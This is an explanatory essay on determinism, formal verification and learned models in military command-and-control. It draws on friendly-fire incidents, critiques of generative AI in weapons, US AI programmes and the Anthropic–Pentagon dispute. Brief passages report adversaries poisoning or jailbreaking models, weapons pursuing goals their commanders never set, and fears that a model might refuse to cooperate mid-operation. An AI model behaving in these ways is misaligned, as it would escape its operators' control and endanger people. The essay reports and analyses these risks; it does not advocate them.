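# Formal verification and deterministic control in military command-and-control systems

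## Command-and-control software and the meaning of "deterministic" and "verified"

Command and control (C2) means directing military forces. A commander works out what is happening, decides what to do, and gives units their orders. The term covers people and procedures as well as software. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes command, which sets the intent and the starting conditions, from control, which adjusts them as the situation changes.

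Software has done part of this work for decades, and for most of that time engineers wrote its rules by hand. Armed forces are now adding *learned models*, programs whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data. Examples include image classifiers that pick out vehicles in drone video and *large language models* (LLMs), which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can operate other software when engineers connect them to tools.

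Critics object that LLMs vary from run to run and make errors nobody can foresee, and some want mathematically proved code wherever the consequences are lethal. The strength of this objection depends on what the software does and on what being "deterministic" or "verified" guarantees. Air defence is a useful example because its chain of decisions is short and investigators have published a good deal about its failures.

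### One engagement, step by step

An engagement begins with software building a picture of moving objects, or tracks. The software combines radar returns, data-link reports from other units, and replies to IFF (identification friend or foe, a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code). It then gives each track a label such as friendly, unknown or hostile. Later steps assume the label is correct, so an error in it affects all of them.

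On 22 March 2003 a battery of Patriot, the US Army's surface-to-air missile system, shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait, killing both crew members. The board of inquiry's report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), partly blames Patriot's classification rules. The system's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which home on a radar's emissions, were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent towards its base met them. The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could not check the track against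 a wider air picture. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed.

Once a track is labelled, a commander must decide what to do about it. A *course of action* (COA) is one candidate plan, such as "engage with the ship's missiles" or "send a fighter to look". Bad plans cause harm more slowly than bad labels, and staff may have hours to catch them, but they do not always succeed. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy Super Hornet over the Red Sea. Earlier that evening, commanders had switched some strike jets to defence against drones and missiles. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the change surprised the ship's captain, who called his superiors to voice concern.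 The night's air-defence brief had not reached every unit, and observers on the cruiser came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed. Link 16, the data link between ships and fighters, had been down for about three hours, and IFF had been faulty for weeks. The ship's picture showed two returning jets as "unknown".

Software must then match interceptors to tracks by deciding which launcher fires, at which track, and in what order. A bad match wastes a missile or leaves an incoming one unopposed. Against ballistic missiles, nobody has time to check the match by hand. Hawley (2017), who drew on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working with the Patriot system, writes in *Patriot Wars* that the details of such an engagement are too complex and too fast for direct human participation.

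Patriot's authority check takes two forms. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. A moment's inattention can therefore lead to a missed shot in semi-automatic mode or an unwanted one in automatic mode. A check can also be too strict. After a second friendly-fire incident in 2003, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to obtain that permission, and Hawley judged that the rule took Patriot out of the fight.

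The second incident happened at the last step, the order. After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so units kept their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion level ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But in automatic mode the software needed only a ready launcher and a hostile track to fire, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile, and the interceptor's seeker picked up a Navy F-18 instead.

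An operator can still abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the director for not doing so. Hawley thought this was hindsight. The Gettysburg case suggests that a last chance to intervene helps little when people are confused. The cruiser fired two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., and a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us". The battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports. The Navy blamed too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025).

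### Deterministic, correct, predictable, explainable

No language model was involved in the Patriot or Gettysburg shootings. The Patriot cases in particular help distinguish four properties that arguments about military AI tend to conflate.

A program is *deterministic* if it always gives the same output for the same input and the same internal state. A deterministic program can therefore respond differently to the same input when its state differs. For example, the order to bring launchers to ready is harmless in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode, with a hostile track on the screen, it launches a missile.

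*Correct* can mean that an output follows the written criteria or that it matches the facts. Patriot's label for the Tornado was correct in the first sense, because the track met every criterion, but it misidentified the aircraft. A deterministic program with a bad rule will repeat its mistake whenever the same conditions recur.

Whether a program is *predictable* depends partly on who is using it. The tactical director either did not know or did not remember what his order would trigger, though an engineer with the manual could have told him. Predictability is also separate from randomness. Nobody can predict a single throw of a die, but the average of a thousand throws is easy to predict, and commanders routinely plan around missiles that hit only some of the time.

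An output is *explainable* if someone can give reasons for it that other people can check. The RAF board gave such reasons for the Tornado, criterion by criterion, but much too late to help the crew. The outputs of learned models are hard to explain even when the models are deterministic. An image classifier with frozen parameters can return the same label for the same picture every time without producing a reason that an analyst could read. Developers cannot interpret the inner workings of the most advanced models, as Richard and colleagues note, so testers mostly have to observe what the models do with selected inputs.

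The difficulty grows when engineers turn a model into an *agent* by adding memory, tools and a control loop. Each step's output becomes the next step's input, so small variations accumulate, and one test case produces a range of outcomes instead of the single result a tester would like.

### What "verified" covers

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must always or never do, such as "no launcher fires at a track that has returned a valid friendly code". *Formal verification* is a computer-checked mathematical proof that a design or program meets its specification under stated assumptions. This is a much stronger claim than passing tests, because a proof covers every case the assumptions allow, including those no tester thought of.

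One common technique is *model checking*, in which a program searches every reachable state of a system for a violation. "Model" here means a description of the system, not a learned model. A crude description of the F-18 incident needs only three facts: whether the launcher is on standby or ready, whether the mode is semi-automatic or automatic, and whether a hostile track is present. That makes eight states. Suppose the specification says that no missile leaves unless an operator has given an order to fire. A model checker would start with the launcher on standby, the mode automatic, and a hostile track present. It would then apply the order to make the launcher ready and report the resulting launch as a violation. This search is trivial, but someone must first write the specification, which is harder, and Patriot's automatic mode existed precisely so that the system could fire without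 an operator's order to fire.

In the Tornado case, engineers could have verified that the software applied its classification criteria correctly, and the battery would still have fired, because the criteria themselves were flawed. A proof also depends on its *trusted base*, which is everything that must work correctly for the proof to hold, including the hardware, compiler, sensors and data. For example, a rule that protects any aircraft returning a friendly code does not protect a friendly aircraft whose transponder has lost power.

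A *constraint solver* finds values that satisfy a set of stated conditions, or shows that none exist. Given four interceptors, three incoming missiles, and rules that the missile heading for a town gets two interceptors and that no interceptor crosses an airliner's route, it returns an assignment or reports that none is possible. A *runtime monitor* checks a system's actions against a specification while the system runs. It might raise an alarm when a launcher goes to ready in automatic mode with a track on the screen. A *shield* is a monitor that blocks a forbidden action before it takes effect. In the same situation, it would hold the missile until an operator confirmed the shot. In a *hybrid design*, a learned model generates a proposal, and deterministic code checks, limits or completes it. For example, an LLM might draft the interceptor assignment, and fixed code would reject any draft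 that sent an interceptor across the airliner's route.

Proof rarely covers a whole system, so the decision to field one usually rests on a broader *assurance case*, a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use. Richard and colleagues divide an assurance case into claims, evidence, and the argument that connects them, and they think the connecting argument is the weakest part of cases for agents. Tests show how a system behaved under test conditions, and the argument has to explain why conditions in the field will be similar.

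Patriot shows that a tolerable error rate can become intolerable when conditions change, even if the code stays the same. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, rated the system's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, with eight successes and a ninth probable. But its protocol was largely automatic, and its operators were trained to trust the software. This suited heavy missile attacks, whereas the war in Iraq involved nine missiles among some 41,000 coalition sorties. Patriot mistakenly hit two friendly aircraft, which is about one per 20,000 sorties but two of the system's eleven engagements.

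### Where learned models sit today

The American programmes are the best documented. They use learned models mainly in the early steps of the chain, to build a picture of the situation and propose what to do.

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, awarded Scale AI the prototype contract for Thunderforge, a planning system. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) reports that the unit asked for software that could summarise large volumes of information, draft operations plans and orders, and wargame courses of action against each other. The first users were to be the commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) says that Microsoft supplies LLM technology, Anduril supplies the modelling and simulation software, and the system's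 agents work "always under human oversight".

Maven Smart System extends further along the targeting chain. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and Palantir is its main software contractor. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around a possible target, and analysts review the label. A recommendation algorithm then ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, and users can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. LLM tools answer questions in plain language and help develop courses of action. A user orders the strike. In *Written Statement for the Record*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Stanley (2026), said the system had over 50,000 users, and US forces relied on it in the 2026 campaign against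 Iran.

The Department of War launched Agent Network in June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The system "does not autonomously select or strike targets", according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Elsewhere the department describes the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it, so the two statements are compatible only if a person still makes the choice near the end of that sequence.

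Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, distinguishes tools that improve a commander's understanding of the situation from tools that suggest courses of action, and places both Thunderforge and Maven in the second group. Such a tool can influence a decision without making it, by leaving out an option.

Much of the rest is still conventional code. Patriot's classification criteria and launch logic are hand-written rules, and its automatic mode descends from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system of the early 1970s. IFF and data links do not depend on learned models either. Planning software also combines learned models with conventional code. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), written for Scale AI, describes Thunderforge agents that will run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight, and those simulations are conventional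 code even when an agent starts them. Public descriptions of Maven do not make clear whether it ranks strike options with a fixed formula or a fitted model. As announced, none of the three programmes lets a learned model give the final order to fire.

People disagree about what role learned models should have. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025) proposes banning generative models, including LLMs, from controlling or guiding any weapon until researchers can predict their hallucinations, the false statements they produce as if true. The Department of War would field learned models quickly, test them as it goes, and keep human judgement central to every targeting decision. Advocates of formal methods would instead build the critical functions from verified code and constraint solvers. Supporters of hybrid designs would let a learned model make proposals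 and use deterministic code to block any that break a written rule.

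## The case for keeping generative models out of weapon control

Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, proposes a moratorium on generative models in weapon control, whether the model runs on board the weapon or remotely. She would lift it once developers can predict hallucinations and have test ranges where they can try safety-critical systems on awkward real-world cases in a controlled setting.

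Cummings thinks hallucinations cannot be eliminated, and neither condition requires it. She wants engineers to know when hallucinations are likely. Her example is self-driving cars, whose vision systems sometimes detect objects that do not exist. If shadows in tunnels made these errors more likely, brighter headlights might remove the shadows. Engineers cannot make a similar adjustment for language models, she argues, because no method reliably predicts when a hallucination will occur or how serious it will be.

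### Four levels of reasoning

Cummings divides an autonomous system's work into four levels of reasoning, each of which depends on the ones below it. The lowest level is skill, such as keeping a drone in balanced flight, which an autopilot does with sensors and feedback loops. The drone must stay balanced before it can do anything else. The second level is rules, the stored procedures the drone follows to stay inside a given area and take pictures there.

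A system needs knowledge-based reasoning when its rules don't cover a situation. In 2023 a Russian jet flew close to an American MQ-9 drone, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rule for this, and time delays kept its remote operators from intervening. A drone capable of knowledge-based reasoning would have worked out that it should change course, altitude or speed.

Cummings reserves the top level, expertise, for decisions with no obvious answer and many unknowns. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq put up a sign in English identifying a plant as a baby milk factory. The United States bombed the plant, calling the sign a ruse and the plant a biological weapons facility. People still dispute whether it was a legitimate target. Anyone deciding whether to strike had to consider what the plant had produced in the past, whether Iraq could have converted it, and why the sign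 was in English.

Cummings accepts symbolic AI (software built from explicit rules and logic) and traditional machine learning, such as computer vision, at the skill and rule levels, where she judges that they have worked well. No drone yet reaches the upper two levels, so people supervise drones remotely. Some developers hope a language model can fill this gap because it appears to reason. Cummings thinks a model that hallucinates would instead add uncertainty to the situations that already have the most.

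The scheme explains why she would treat an autopilot and a language model differently. It is less helpful for deciding when a situation is beyond the level a system can handle. The Tornado fitted a rule in Patriot's software, and nothing in that rule could be used to detect that the situation called for judgement.

Cummings also plots AI systems by safety-criticality on the vertical axis and non-determinism on the horizontal. Safety-criticality is the likelihood that a failure will severely injure or kill someone, and non-determinism is the likelihood that the AI will respond differently to the same input. Robot vacuum cleaners are near the bottom whether they follow a fixed path or wander, because they are small and slow. Software that judges a person's mood is around the middle, since a therapy chatbot that misjudges a user can do real harm. Self-driving cars are near the top right corner,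 and generative AI in weapons is in the corner itself.

The positions on the plot are Cummings's estimates and are not based on measurements. The horizontal axis also relies on the assumption that neural networks are non-deterministic, which is not true of every network. But she allows that a quantitative estimate of uncertainty could replace that axis, which would make the plot more persuasive.

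### The evidence and its age

Much of the paper's evidence concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Without substantial human help, GPT-4 planned successfully in about 12% of attempts. It succeeded in 10.3% of attempts at a route-planning task, and in 14.7% when researchers visualised the grid to help it. Cummings also cites 2024 studies that found GPT-4 hallucination rates of 28.6% in scientific writing and 58% in legal analysis, and OpenAI's own figures of 33% to 79% for what were then its latest models.

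Cummings chose GPT-4 because she counted only formally published research, and no newer model had a comparable published record. Formal publication is slow, so this rule favours old models. GPT-4's planning scores are now out of date, because leading models in late 2026 plan, calculate and use tools far better. Anyone who still argues that language models cannot plan needs test results from current models. Armed forces already use these models for planning. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) lists operational planning among the uses that US national security agencies make of Claude, the LLM built by his company, Anthropic.

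Her argument about prediction has held up better, because a model that makes fewer errors can still make them without warning. Amodei also says in his statement that frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. In September 2026, Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional commission that small changes in a statistical system's input can produce substantially different outputs, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

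A language model's error rate on one task is a poor guide to its error rate on another. In an older study, researchers gave a model source documents to draw on, a common remedy for hallucination. It still hallucinated in 27.6% of cases when summarising news and in 68.6% when turning data into text. Newer models may do much better on both tasks, but a weapon's developers would still need the error rate for the weapon's own task under combat conditions.

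Cummings's most durable evidence comes from self-driving cars rather than language models. In March 2023 a self-driving car made by Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The car's sensors had detected the bus, but its software misidentified it and in effect filtered out the rear half. Missed detections like this account for about 10% of self-driving crashes in federal data. False detections cause about twice as many, usually when a car brakes hard for an object that is not there and the vehicle behind hits it.

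This evidence does not clearly support a ban on generative AI alone, because the errors came from computer vision, which Cummings accepts at the lower levels of reasoning. She acknowledges this tension, and writes that the record of self-driving cars raises serious questions about using any AI to control or target weapons, especially in the confusion of battle, though she thinks AI might manage a strike on a building on a sunny day. Her examples suggest that a ban should depend at least as much on how uncertain the situation is as on the type of model.

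She also compares how long each technology took to mature. Military drones had 30 years of research and development before the Predator's first deployment in 1995. Self-driving cars had four years of military competitions before Google took up the work, and generative AI had no military development phase. How engineers used that time matters more than its length. Years of testing exposed the drones' weaknesses, and the armed forces bore the losses from early failures.

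Cummings concedes that this history also creates a difficulty for a ban. Developers of self-driving cars did not know how common phantom braking was until they collected data on real roads, and she thinks generative AI probably cannot mature through simulation alone either. If a ban keeps armed forces from using it in combat, they will take longer to find its failures. She proposes test ranges, though she admits they would be very expensive.

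### What could go wrong inside a weapon

*The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, 2025) gives a fuller account of how errors could cause harm. Boulanin, who directs AI governance research at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, begins with the reasons an armed force might want the technology. Older vision software recognises separate objects, whereas a generative model could describe a whole scene, suggest why people are running towards something, and perhaps help a weapon tell fighters from civilians or the wounded. It could also let a weapon talk to people on the battlefield, and could change a plan when something unexpected happened.

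Each of these abilities can fail in its own way. A wrong description of a scene could make an attack look acceptable when it would kill civilians. A model trained on little data from a language or culture might not recognise an offer of surrender. A weapon that revised its own plan might pursue intermediate goals that its commander never intended, or enter territory it was supposed to avoid.

Adversaries could also cause failures deliberately. Developers train general-purpose models largely on internet data, where adversaries can plant material designed to corrupt them. They can also "jailbreak" a finished model by crafting inputs that make it ignore its restrictions.

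Boulanin's last group of risks can arise even when the system works as intended. Faster operations leave commanders less time to think and make them more dependent on machines. Opaque models also make it harder to comply with the law. Researchers at his institute concluded that lawful use of an autonomous weapon depends on people being able to foresee its effects, operate it within the rules of war and trace its actions to someone responsible. All three are harder when even a model's developers struggle to explain its behaviour.

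He grants that there is a reasonable case for a pause until researchers can properly evaluate reliability. He does not recommend one, because he expects the United States, China and Russia to reject it, and to distrust each other if they did agree. Instead, he would have armed forces limit which targets a weapon may engage and where and for how long it may operate, test it for a well-defined use, and revalidate it after every significant update.

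Boulanin also lists a stricter measure, that armed forces should not use a weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate and control. He reports that nobody has a formal method for evaluating the reliability of generative models. An armed force that took both points seriously would keep these models out of many weapons anyway, so in practice he and Cummings differ mainly over enforcement. Inspectors could enforce her rule by checking whether a weapon contains a generative model. His measure depends on each armed force judging its own weapons honestly, and he warns that military rivalry and commercial pressure could push some to adopt the technology too early.

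### How far an exclusion might reach

Cummings's ban falls in the middle of the range of possible exclusions. The narrowest would keep AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Progressively wider ones would keep it out of fully autonomous weapons, all weapon control, all targeting advice, or C2 as a whole.

American policy is clearest on nuclear use. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, says it allows AI in early warning and strategic communications but leaves final authorisation to people.

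One of the best-known nuclear near misses began with a false early warning. In 1983 the Soviet satellite system Oko, which long predated today's learned models, wrongly reported an American launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew that the system was new and did not believe the report. In *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, an opinion piece that argues for keeping AI out of nuclear command and control entirely, Getto (2026) asks what Petrov would have done with dozens of confident alerts at once. Requiring a human to make the launch decision is a weak safeguard if everything that person knows about the attack comes from a faulty model.

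The next step up is fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no person involved. The Pentagon does not ban them. Its 2023 directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase open to interpretation. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force. The House passed its version of the bill in July 2026, but Senate Democrats blocked theirs in protest at the war with Iran, and War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* describes it as stalled since then. Anthropic has set its own limit at fully autonomous weapons, but it covers only Claude.

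Cummings would go further and cover weapons that people supervise, but only where the AI is generative. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, also propose closer oversight, but not a ban, for any system that depends on machine learning and contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, whether or not a person supervises it.

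The widest rule would exclude generative AI from all of C2, and Cummings comes close to this position at the end of her paper. She writes that generative AI has no place in any safety-critical system, which she defines as one that could directly or indirectly injure or kill someone. Taken literally, her definition would cover software that schedules fuel deliveries to a unit under attack. Boulanin, by contrast, expects armed forces to use generative models for logistics, maintenance and intelligence analysis.

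### Anthropic and the Department of War

In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses" on a new department platform. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the negotiations in detail.

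Anthropic's position on weapons was much narrower than Cummings's. Amodei supported partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, and thought that fully autonomous ones might eventually be critical to national defence. He objected that current models were too unreliable and that proper guardrails did not exist. He offered to work with the department on research to improve reliability.

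The department replied that the law already limits what it may do, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" terms. He later accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides therefore disagreed less about immediate plans than about who should have authority to change them.

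One practical argument for the department's position is that commanders who build a model into their operations need to know it will be available. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. Anthropic maintains that its two exceptions concern broad areas of use and give it no part in operational decisions.

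On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The formal designations followed in March, under two statutes. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts and has won one case and lost the other.

On 27 August the California district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also found that the first statute, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, did not apply. According to the undisputed evidence, Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and its usage limits exist only in contracts.

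On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority, but not the dissenting judge, read the second statute as requiring no malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The California court's permanent injunction still blocks the first designation, but the department can use the second to exclude Anthropic from its contracts (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse judged a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive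 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026).

The appeals court accepted that the department reasonably feared Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. Like Cummings's argument, this one is about unpredictability, but Cummings worries that a model will act on something false, and the department worries that it will fail to act. The department's argument is hard to limit to one company, and in California the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. An armed force that relies on any language model needs a way to carry on if the model refuses or fails.

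### Models that only advise

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that the dispute's focus on human oversight and company red lines obscures the fact that generative models are inaccurate. They fabricate answers and perform poorly in situations unlike their training data, which arise constantly in war. Often the only difference between an autonomous weapon and a system that advises on targets is a person who is likely to defer to the machine. Khlaaf concludes that if Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons, it is also too unreliable to advise on targets.

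Khlaaf says that generative models are often only 50% accurate, but accuracy varies too much between tasks for a single figure to be decisive. Her conclusion also depends on how many errors human reviewers catch. If a model recommends 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong, reviewers who catch one error in ten let 45 bad recommendations through, while reviewers who catch nine in ten let through five.

Reviewers catch more when they have time and independent information. Getto describes a person who must approve a thousand recommendations in a day. Over an eight-hour shift, that leaves less than 30 seconds for each, barely enough to read it, let alone check it against another source. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told the congressional commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Khlaaf's inference is strong in these conditions but weaker for a plan that staff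 can examine for several hours.

This is a serious objection to Anthropic's limit, which permits targeting advice as long as a person makes the final decision. It is a weaker objection to Cummings's proposal, because her ban covers models that "guide" a weapon. She writes that generative AI is not ready even as an assistive tool in weapon systems, and she expects human supervision to fail under time pressure because false information would overwhelm the people checking it.

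It is difficult to decide where guidance begins. Suppose a language model summarises a hundred intelligence reports and omits the one that mentions families sheltering in a warehouse. An analyst reads the summary and nominates the warehouse as a target, conventional software selects a missile, and a commander approves the strike. The model never controlled a weapon or recommended a target, yet its omission may have determined the outcome. The rule that Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose could cover this case if regulators counted the summary as a contribution to the decision.

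Applying such a rule would require records of what the model produced and how people used it. Without them, it is hard to know how often reviewers catch a model's mistakes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the same hearing that the US military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributed to wrongful targeting of civilians. According to Military Times, the Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2026 that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and that funding for its data platform had ended.

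Banning all targeting advice would avoid the measurement problem, but it would also remove useful warnings. The same model might have found the report about the families when a tired analyst missed it. A narrower rule could let models raise objections to a strike but never nominate a target. False objections would then take time to check, which planners preparing the next day's strikes can usually spare but a Patriot crew with one minute to decide cannot.

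## The case for fielding learned models under testing and human judgement

Keeping learned models out of C2 leaves the work to people, who also make mistakes and are inconsistent. USS Gettysburg shot down a jet from its own strike group with no learned model involved. Advocates of fielding therefore compare a model with the staff who do the job now, on the same problem and with the same time to solve it. If the model makes fewer errors, waiting until researchers can predict them means accepting the staff's additional errors in the meantime.

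Waiting also carries risks when an enemy is already attacking. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that a space-based interceptor might have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it released decoys (The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*). In a memo signed in September, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. The memo covers approvals for counter-drone equipment, not AI, but the reasoning is the same. Where tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials must grant interim approval so that troops can use the equipment while the paperwork continues (ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*).

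Some critics accept much of this. ARI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, grants that sensors now send a headquarters far more data than its analysts can examine, and that a drone whose radio link has been jammed must either act alone or become useless. But it objects that a model is most likely to go wrong in these same conditions, when its surroundings least resemble its training data and nobody can intervene.

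Commanders have begun to offer evidence from combat. Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said an AI tool "saved a lot of aircraft" in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran (Seck, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, 2026). His opinion deserves some weight, but it doesn't show how many of those aircraft would have survived without the tool.

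### Thirty days to adopt a model

In January 2026, the Pentagon made it policy to adopt AI quickly. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe the two main measures in its AI strategy. The department must adopt frontier models, the most capable ones available, within 30 days of their release. A Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute, including testing requirements.

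A 30-day rule makes sense if models improve faster than testers can work. A two-year test programme begun with GPT-4 would have certified a model that nobody wanted to use by the time it finished. Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, and that testing a system once and then using it indefinitely does not suit models that change constantly, but they object that the department has not built the means to evaluate what it adopts. In May 2026 the department increased the number of authorised suppliers of frontier models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. In June a presidential memorandum made assurance one of its four pillars but assigned no office or money to it.

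They add that hasty evaluation can defeat its own purpose, because people stop using tools they have learned to distrust. For example, in tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a pilot who was convinced that an AI assistant would endanger him switched it off before it could help, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

The main written safeguard is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires human judgement over the use of force and realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get an operator's input before continuing. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some supervised weapons from these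 approvals, including those that defend a base or ship against attacks that arrive too fast for people to handle one by one.

The directive fits poorly with a policy of monthly replacement. If a new algorithm takes an autonomous weapon outside what officials approved, the weapon must go through the senior review again. The directive also says the department's AI will have "explicit, well-defined uses" and that testing will cover those uses throughout a system's life. Engineers can meet that standard for a program that recognises tanks, but it is much harder to meet for an LLM used both to summarise reports and to rank targets.

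The directive applies only to weapons, so it may not cover planning software, such as a tool that drafts a target list. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating a software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The directive is also department policy, not law, so the Barrier Removal Board might be able to waive its testing rules. The Senate's stalled defence bill would write some of the rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, so the board could not waive them. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill would also require human judgement whenever the military plans attacks with AI, though it does not specify what that judgement would involve.

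The directive may soon change, or may have changed already. Michael told the Senate in May that it "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline, but Military Times was still citing the 2023 version on 16 September.

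In April the Pentagon revised its manual on how the armed forces choose targets, without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the manual describes current practice as a human initiating actions and looks ahead to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but this describes current practice, and the manual's new chapter is about the future. A case for fielding learned models that depends on human judgement becomes weaker if the human's role shrinks from deciding to monitoring.

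### The Air Force's experiments

The best public comparison of software with staff comes from a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each experiment, software companies spend about two weeks working beside battle managers in Las Vegas. They build tools for one part of the battle managers' job, then try them on simulated problems.

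DASH-2, in the summer of 2025, focused on choosing a weapon for a target. Six company teams and one Air Force team watched crews work unaided and designed tools to help them. Crews with the tools then competed against crews without them. A Space Force general on the project told The War Zone that the software took roughly eight seconds to generate courses of action (COAs), while the operators took 16 minutes. The software produced ten COAs and the operators produced three, but not all of the software's COAs were viable, and some called for an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather.

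Henley, who writes for the public affairs office of the wing that hosted the event, gives a more enthusiastic official account in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. She reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the software was about as accurate as people.

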